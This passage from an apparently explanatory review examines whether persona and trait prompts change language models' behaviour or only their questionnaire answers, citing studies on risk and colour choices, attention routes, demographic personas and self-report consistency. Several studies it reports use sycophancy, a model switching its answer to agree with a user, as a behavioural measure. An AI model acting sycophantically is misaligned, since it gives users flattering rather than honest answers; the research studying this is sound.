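Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. A model can achieve the directional result simply by choosing the option the prompt names, so that result does not establish good specificity. The neutral prompt names no option, so it tests whether the model can keep the two attributes apart. When choices shifted in both the neutral and unstated states, they almost always shifted in the same direction (1,237 of 1,240 cases in the worlds). The neutral sentence evidently failed to cancel an association the model already made.

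The models might simply associate intense options with each other, since risk-seeking and vivid colours are both the more intense option. To check, the researchers tried pairs without that contrast. Most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts still shifted with the user's attitude to waiting. When the choice was between red and blue of equal saturation, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B shifted on almost none of the 40 items, while Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3.5-9B shifted on more than four-fifths. Intensity may therefore explain much of the spread to unrelated items in some models, but not in all.

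A model could also appear specific by ignoring the risk instruction, so the researchers measured the instruction's effect on choices about risk too. A neutral colour preference left this effect intact. A preference for muted colours sometimes weakened it by making the models choose the risky option less often. The association between risk and colour therefore works in both directions.

In 515 of 800 combinations of model and item, the model reported the neutral preference with at least 90 per cent accuracy but still shifted its choices by more than .15. The models could usually report the preference but didn't apply it, just as some models can name an item's trait but don't answer accordingly.

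This can distort a study of the instructed attribute itself. In 60 investment choices, the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. Changing the user from risk-averse to risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 when it had the muted one. These figures are averages over five models, two of which showed little or no such difference.

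### Tracing the shift through attention

Ren and colleagues also investigated how the risk instruction influences the colour choice. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier text. The model might draw on the risk sentence while processing the neutral sentence, so that its internal representation of "no preference" already favours one colour. Or it might draw on the risk sentence directly when it compares the options.

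The researchers blocked each route in turn. Blocking the first route lowered sensitivity in only one of the five models and raised average sensitivity from .328 to .404. Blocking the second route lowered sensitivity by 72 to 88 per cent, and the models still reported the neutral preference correctly at least 97.7 per cent of the time. Most of the influence therefore enters when the model compares the options.

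Another experiment examined why a directional preference prevents the shift. For each word, a model stores a key, which helps determine how much weight the word gets when the model processes later words, and a value, which is the information passed on to them. Giving the neutral sentence the attention pattern of a directional one reduced average sensitivity by only 17 per cent, whereas giving it the directional sentence's values reduced it by 94.5 per cent. The model can apparently still use the risk instruction, but a stated preference adds a signal strong enough to outweigh it.

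The experiment shows that the model draws on the instruction when it compares the options, but this isn't clear evidence for instruction matching, because the influence could come from the words or from a construct. By then the model has processed the risk sentence through many layers, so the stored values it retrieves contain more than the wording and may include an inferred attitude and everything associated with it.

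The wanted and unwanted effects are hard to separate. Blocking the 20 per cent of attention units that contributed most to the second route cut average sensitivity from .328 to .096, but it also removed almost half of the risk instruction's effect on choices about risk.

### Real traits also correlate

Traits correlate in people, so perfect specificity would be unrealistic. A model that portrays a typical extravert should also become somewhat less anxious. This doesn't apply to colour in the neutral state, because a user who has no colour preference shouldn't choose differently because of an attitude to risk. Personality studies, however, usually leave the other traits unstated, so they need a comparison with people.

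If researchers know how strongly two traits correlate in people, they can calculate how far the second should move:

expected non-target shift = correlation in people × target shift

Both shifts are measured in human standard deviations. Suppose extraversion and neuroticism correlate at −.3, and an instruction raises extraversion by 2 standard deviations. An accurate portrayal of extraverts would then lower neuroticism by about 0.6, while a fall of 1.5 would mean that the model exaggerates the association.

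A correlation can't exceed 1 in size, so the non-target shift should never be larger than the target shift. But in the GPT-3.5 result described at the start, an extraversion instruction raised extraversion by 0.58 points and lowered neuroticism by 1.54. No plausible difference in the spread of the two scales could explain that. The scale's ceiling may have hidden part of the rise in extraversion, which started at 4.00, and the generated description may have mentioned calmness.

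Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how changes in one characteristic spread to others, using 24 characteristics that ranged from agreeableness and neuroticism to power-seeking. They raised one at a time with instructions, examples or further training, and had another model score the free-text responses. On average, the other characteristics typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target.

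They then tested how well human psychology predicted the spread after training on example responses. They matched each characteristic to the nearest human construct and had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 estimate the correlations between these constructs from its knowledge of the research. These estimates correlated with the observed spread at .32, a moderate success given that agreement among the three models tested was only .69. But a cruder predictor, the average shift in a characteristic across all the other training runs regardless of target, correlated more strongly, at .58.

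Much of the spread was therefore unrelated to the target. In one model it was largely a return towards how the model answered before instruction tuning, and a prompt may not cause such a return. Still, researchers who compare prompted non-target shifts with human correlations should measure those shifts from the irrelevant-instruction baseline described earlier.

### Agreeable answers, unchanged choices

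Evidence that trait prompts also affect writing is fairly easy to find. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that naming a Big Five trait in the prompt generally raised that trait in generated dialogue, most clearly for openness and neuroticism. But telling a model to be anxious is close to telling it to write like an anxious person, so tasks that don't involve describing or expressing the trait are a harder test.

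Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used two such tasks in *The Personality Illusion* to test twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first, the model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw the same dilemma with a conflicting opinion from the user. Changing its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophancy. Agreeable people tend to conform, so a persona built from agreeableness keywords should increase sycophancy. The second task was the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them. A persona high in self-regulation should turn over fewer cards.

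For each persona, Han and colleagues tried three styles of prompt and used logistic regression to predict whether an output came from the persona or from a default prompt. A coefficient of *b* means that an increase of one standard deviation in the measure multiplies the odds that the output came from the persona by e^*b*.

| Persona | Measure | Coefficient, range over prompt styles |
|---|---|---|
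| Agreeableness | Questionnaire score for agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulation | Questionnaire score for self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulation | Risk-taking in the card task | −0.14 to 0.20 |

A coefficient of 3.95 for agreeableness, within the table's range, multiplies the odds by about 52, while a coefficient of 0.03 for sycophancy multiplies them by 1.03. The persona was apparent almost immediately from the questionnaire answers but barely detectable from the choices. Behavioural results were statistically significant only for sycophancy, and those were inconsistent across prompt styles.

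The same regressions suggest poor specificity. The self-regulation persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation itself, which is understandable because the two constructs are close. It also had negative coefficients for agreeableness and openness, and Han and colleagues conclude that the persona lowered both. That conclusion is less secure because all six questionnaire scores were in one equation. A negative coefficient for agreeableness means only that, among outputs with equal scores on the other five, the less agreeable ones were more likely to come from the persona. The coefficient could be negative even if the persona left agreeableness unchanged or raised it. Comparing the mean scores with and without the persona would show whether it lowered either trait.

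### Demographic personas and everyday replies

Demographic labels test both specificity and transfer. Since they share almost no wording with questionnaire items, pure matching predicts little change in the answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that such labels can change answers by about as much as real groups differ. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, changed one detail at a time, and had the models answer 68 questionnaire items about work. Changing job role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, while the real groups differed by 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. Changing gender moved the answers by only 0.06.

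The relationships between constructs were less accurate. Of seven indirect paths (where one construct affects another through a third) that were absent among the real employees, four were statistically significant in the models' answers. A model can therefore reproduce a difference between two groups and still link constructs that are unrelated in people.

Song and colleagues tested whether such shifts extend beyond questionnaires. They gave seven models eight demographic personas and measured ten values in two ways. First, the models answered both versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, PVQ-40 and PVQ-21. Second, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to prewritten responses to realistic queries, the same responses they had used to test recognition. On this second measure, the security score for a persona rises if the persona makes responses tagged with security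 more probable.

They compared the resulting shifts with group differences in the European Social Survey, using the cosine between the two sets of ten numbers. A cosine of 1 means the values rose and fell in the same pattern as in the human data, and −1 means the reverse pattern.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Response probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | .42 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .13 | .62 |
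| Aged 20–39 | .95 | .60 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .82 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | .69 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .78 | .65 |
| Below university | .53 | .71 | −.40 |
| University or higher | .10 | −.42 | .35 |
| **Mean** | **.60** | **.47** | **−.03** |

The questionnaire shifts mostly followed the human pattern, which is evidence against pure matching. Relative to the spread between values, however, they were 3 to 3.5 times as large as the human differences. The response probabilities also changed, by about half as much as the questionnaire scores, but on average their pattern was unrelated to the human one.

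The last column does show a pattern, though. Men's and women's differences from the average are roughly mirror images, so cosines of −.59 and .62 suggest that the male and female personas moved the probabilities in much the same direction. The two political personas show the same pattern. Adding any persona may therefore have had a general effect, perhaps on which style of reply was probable, that hid a smaller effect of the particular group. Song and colleagues measured every shift from a prompt with no persona, so the shifts would include any such general effect. Subtracting the female shift from the male one would remove the shared part and make any transfer easier to detect.

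### When self-reports predict behaviour

Big Five items describe a person's general tendencies, while most behavioural tasks concern one specific choice. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mismatch explains the failures. They compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes towards it. The questionnaire's items name the task, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

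Eleven models answered the questionnaires and did four tasks, including the card game and the sycophancy task. The other two measured honesty, by whether a model's confidence in its answers held up when it reviewed them, and implicit bias, by whether it paired social groups with stereotyped words. The researchers varied settings such as temperature and system prompt, then correlated each model's behaviour with its self-reports across about 54 runs. The table gives the average correlations for the task-specific questionnaire. Its last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of session predicted its behaviour in the other.

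| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was .40, similar to the link between intention and behaviour in people. The correlation for implicit bias was negative, meaning that runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped pairings. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing, as the best average correlation for any trait was about .07, even when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation.

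A link between questionnaire answers and behaviour within one conversation is weak evidence for a trait. The questionnaire describes a way of doing the task, such as playing for gains, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that models tend to adopt a policy they have just evaluated. The questionnaire then works like an instruction, and a model that follows it is matching its wording. Sycophancy fits this account best, because its link disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. Honesty kept most of its link, so something other than the visible answers must connect the questionnaire to the behaviour, perhaps a stable habit from training. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a reliably positive overall correlation across conversations.

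The researchers then replaced the varied settings with 30 character descriptions. These made self-reports more stable between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. They didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. A persona can therefore make a model's self-description more consistent without making its behaviour match. The descriptions covered whole characters rather than single traits, so this result doesn't show what "You are agreeable" would do.

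### Is the behavioural task at fault?

When a persona changes a model's questionnaire answers but not its behaviour, the reason may lie more in the task than in the model. Kocielnik and colleagues note that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20 in people. We would therefore expect a persona that raised agreeableness by 1 standard deviation to raise sycophancy by at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and one that raised it by 2 to raise sycophancy by at most about 0.4. Han and colleagues report logistic coefficients for sycophancy from −0.05 to 0.32, which are close to differences in standard deviations when effects are small. These results rule out a strong effect on behaviour, but not the weak one we would expect from human data.

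It may also be that nothing changes how models behave on these tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues' study of edited activations provides a check. They used several kinds of direction to try to make models more or less willing to take risks. Besides the card game, they used a task in which each pump of a balloon earns more money but may burst it. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The table gives the share of combinations of model, method and measure that met this threshold.

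| Source of the direction | Risk-taking tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers, or Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions for the task ("Flip as many cards as possible") | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

Editing activations can clearly change behaviour on the tasks, since directions derived from the model's own choices did so every time. Directions derived from trait descriptions never did, even at higher strengths. Those derived from task instructions seemed to affect both kinds of measure, but only 32 per cent of their behavioural effect remained after the researchers removed surface features such as references to large quantities. The methods ranked in a similar order with prompts instead of edited activations.

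The researchers also combined a direction that moved behaviour with the reverse of one that moved self-reports. In 77 per cent of cases, the model then described itself as more of a risk-taker while taking fewer risks, or as less of one while taking more. Any connection between the two measures inside these models is too weak to keep them in agreement.

This answers only part of the objection, because a task can respond to intervention without measuring the trait. Directions built from a model's choices in one task kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other. If the card game and the balloon game both measured a general willingness to take risks, much more should have carried over. People's risk-taking also varies between situations, but it has a general component. The trait descriptions may have failed because these models have no general disposition to take risks that such descriptions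 could affect, or because neither game measures one well.

The response probabilities that Song and colleagues used have better support. The researchers found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which of the prewritten responses those people identified with, and they tested this only on people whose data they had left out when linking responses to values and traits. The responses and the questionnaires are therefore related in people. That doesn't prove the probabilities are a good measure of a model's behaviour, but it makes unsuitable items a less likely explanation for the missing transfer.

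Questionnaire answers and behaviour can also disagree when the task is closer to the questionnaire. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs (2026)* turned questionnaire statements into scenarios and found that, across 25 models given no trait instruction, self-reports often failed to predict which models would act on a statement most. Some of this disagreement may be sensible, since a model that generally favours considering other people's perspectives might still advise against it when the other person's view is harmful.

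Some studies do find transfer. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models towards each of two Myers-Briggs preferences, Thinking, which emphasises logic, and Feeling, which emphasises empathy and personal values. They also tried prompts. In the three models with results for both methods, prompts moved the questionnaire answers much further. The share of Feeling answers was 87 to 96 per cent under a Feeling prompt, compared with 54 to 83 per cent after Feeling training. It was 2 to 9 per cent under a Thinking prompt, compared with 30 to 41 per cent after Thinking training.

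In one of their behavioural tasks, the model chose between machines with uncertain rewards, some of which it had seen tried less often than others. The next table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine.

| Version of the model | No prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained towards Feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Trained towards Thinking | 84.2% | – |

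The prompt about logic and consistency raised the trained Feeling model's figure by 35 points without mentioning machines, so its effect transferred to a choice it didn't restate. The same prompt had little effect on the original model's figure, although it moved questionnaire answers a long way, so the size of a questionnaire shift is a poor guide to the size of a behavioural one. It is also unclear why a logical person would prefer unfamiliar machines. Without human data on that link, the change may reflect a learned association rather than the trait.

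*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities (2026)* compared its results with human research. Editing activations to induce Big Five traits changed benchmark performance in the direction expected from people in 14 of 19 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a result at least this good about 3 per cent of the time, but they are probably not independent because the same traits and tests recur.

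A convincing transfer test therefore needs a task in which a direct instruction changes the model's behaviour, people's behaviour correlates with the trait, and nothing overlaps with the content of the trait instruction. The last requirement conflicts with the common practice of making instructions concrete. *Interpolative Decoding (2025)*, for example, used descriptions such as "You have a short temper, reacting aggressively if someone misbehaves" to influence how models shared money with a coworker. Concrete wording probably makes an effect on behaviour more likely, but the closer the wording is to the task situation, the more easily instruction matching can explain the effect. If the trait instruction is "You talk a lot", a suitable task might be planning a free weekend, with a group hike and a solo hike among the options. The researcher would first confirm that the instruction "Choose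 group activities" changes the plan and that extraverted people choose the group hike more often.
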